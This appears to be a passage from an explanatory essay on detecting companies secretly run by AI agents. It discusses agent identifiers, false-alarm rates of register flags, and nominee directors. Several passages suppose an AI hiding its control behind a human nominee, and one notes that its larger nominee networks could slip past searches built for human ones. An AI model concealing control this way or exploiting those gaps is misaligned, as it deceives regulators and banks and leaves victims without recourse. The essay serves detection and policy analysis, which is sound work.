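*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) suggests that an agent's record could contain a unique identifier for the agent, another for its owner, a measure of its response time and a hash of its model. The hash is a short code calculated from the file of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If an agent asked a bank to make a payment for Tarn Street, the bank could compare the agent's declared owner with the owner on the company register. If the two didn't match, the bank would have a good reason to investigate.

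A match would prove much less. If Pell had registered the agent as well as the company, both records would wrongly name her. The hash doesn't solve this, since every exact copy of a downloadable model has the same hash. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* acknowledges that agents rarely disclose everything in their records.

*AI Identity* adds that nobody can enforce a rule of one identity per running copy without tying the identity to particular hardware. It also finds no technical standard that covers the whole life of a delegation, in which a human gives authority to an agent and the agent may pass some of it to other agents. The certificates in the A-corp proposal are meant to fill part of that gap.

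Identifiers would work best for the company that Reeve openly owns, where the agent deals with banks and suppliers itself. They would work worst for Pell's company, where the AI might only send her messages and the bank would receive a routine payment order from an ordinary customer.

### Why most alarms would be false

A registrar could combine some of this evidence into an automatic flag. Suppose that an AI secretly controls 1,000 of a register's 5 million companies, and that the flag catches 90% of them and wrongly marks 1% of the others. These numbers are invented, but they err in the flag's favor.

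If a register listed 5 million companies and 1,000 of them were secretly controlled by an AI, a flag that caught 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly marked 1% of the rest would mark 900 companies correctly and 49,990 incorrectly. Only about 1.8% of the 50,890 flagged companies would be controlled by an AI. Companies without a hidden AI are so numerous that even a small error rate would produce more false alarms than correct flags.

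A second check on the marked companies could change this greatly. The next table assumes that the second check has the same error rates as the first and is independent of it, so an innocent company that the first check wrongly marked is no more likely than any other innocent company to fail the second. The last row instead shows the result if the checks shared some mistakes and the second wrongly confirmed 20% of the false alarms.

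| Checks | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | AI-controlled companies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 900 | 49,990 | 1.8% | 100 |
| A second, independent check | 810 | about 500 | 62% | 190 |
| A second check with shared mistakes | 810 | about 10,000 | 7.5% | 190 |

If each investigation took half a day, a team of 20, like the one Companies House had in 2018, would need more than five years to work through the alarms from the single flag. Adding the independent check would cut this to about seven weeks, but that check would wrongly clear another 90 AI-controlled companies.

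It is hard to design independent checks using register data alone. A formation agent who is a director of 200 dormant companies will probably have registered them all at one address, so searches for directors with many companies and for addresses with many companies would both wrongly flag them. A bank's account history is a better second check because it comes from a different source. Banks could not hand over the histories of 50,000 mostly innocent companies without a strong legal reason, but they could run the check themselves and report only the companies that failed it.

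The result also depends on how common hidden AI control is. If an AI secretly controlled 50,000 of the 5 million companies, the single flag would produce 45,000 correct alarms and 49,500 false ones, so almost half would be right. Nobody knows the true number. There is also no set of confirmed cases to test whether a flag catches 90% of AI-controlled companies or 10%, so a registrar might not find out if its flag performed badly.

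Some false alarms would still be useful. Flagging people who front many companies would mostly identify nominees for human owners, whom registrars also want to find.

### How far human nominees are a guide

Pell's passport, share certificate and declaration are the same whether Reeve or an AI instructs her, so a check of those documents that misses Reeve will also miss an AI. Her fee and risk of prosecution could also be the same.

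In ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), Knobel proposes that every company should have at least one human who is liable for it, with a new check whenever the ownership changes. Countries could require this person to live locally and appear at a bank or police station, or have a licensed professional confirm that the person is human. He would also suspend remote company formation until officials can tell real videos from AI-generated ones. EU countries could not do that under current EU law, which requires them to offer online formation for at least some private companies.

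The proposal would stop an AI from forming a company under an invented identity, and it would give victims someone to pursue. But a nominee such as Pell could still meet the requirement by going to a police station in person. Knobel recognises that an AI could hire a nominee remotely, but replies that at least one human would then be involved. A human's involvement is enough if the aim is to have someone liable, but it would not show who makes the company's decisions.

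The comparison is weaker when investigators follow the money. A human who hides behind a nominee usually wants to spend the profits eventually, on something traceable like a house or a car. An AI might spend everything on computing or leave it in the company. Punishment differs as well. The prospect of prison may deter Reeve, but Knobel argues that no penalty would deter an AI agent. Arbel and colleagues expect the threat of losing money to work, and both views could be right for different AI systems.

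A nominee network run by an AI may differ from one run by people most in its scale. The shop directors in the BBC's investigation each had dozens of companies, partly because recruiting and managing nominees takes effort, and those clusters helped reporters find them. An AI could manage far more relationships, so it would have less need to reuse the same people, and searches that work on human networks could miss it.

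Knobel thinks that companies with no human behind them may already exist, but he gives no example. For now, a human using an AI to instruct a nominee seems more likely. Chesterman warns in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) that giving AI systems legal personality could let people hide behind "synthetic fronts". People could also try this with an AI that has no legal status. If investigators found that software had been sending Pell her orders, they would still need to ask who had set it up and who was paying for it.
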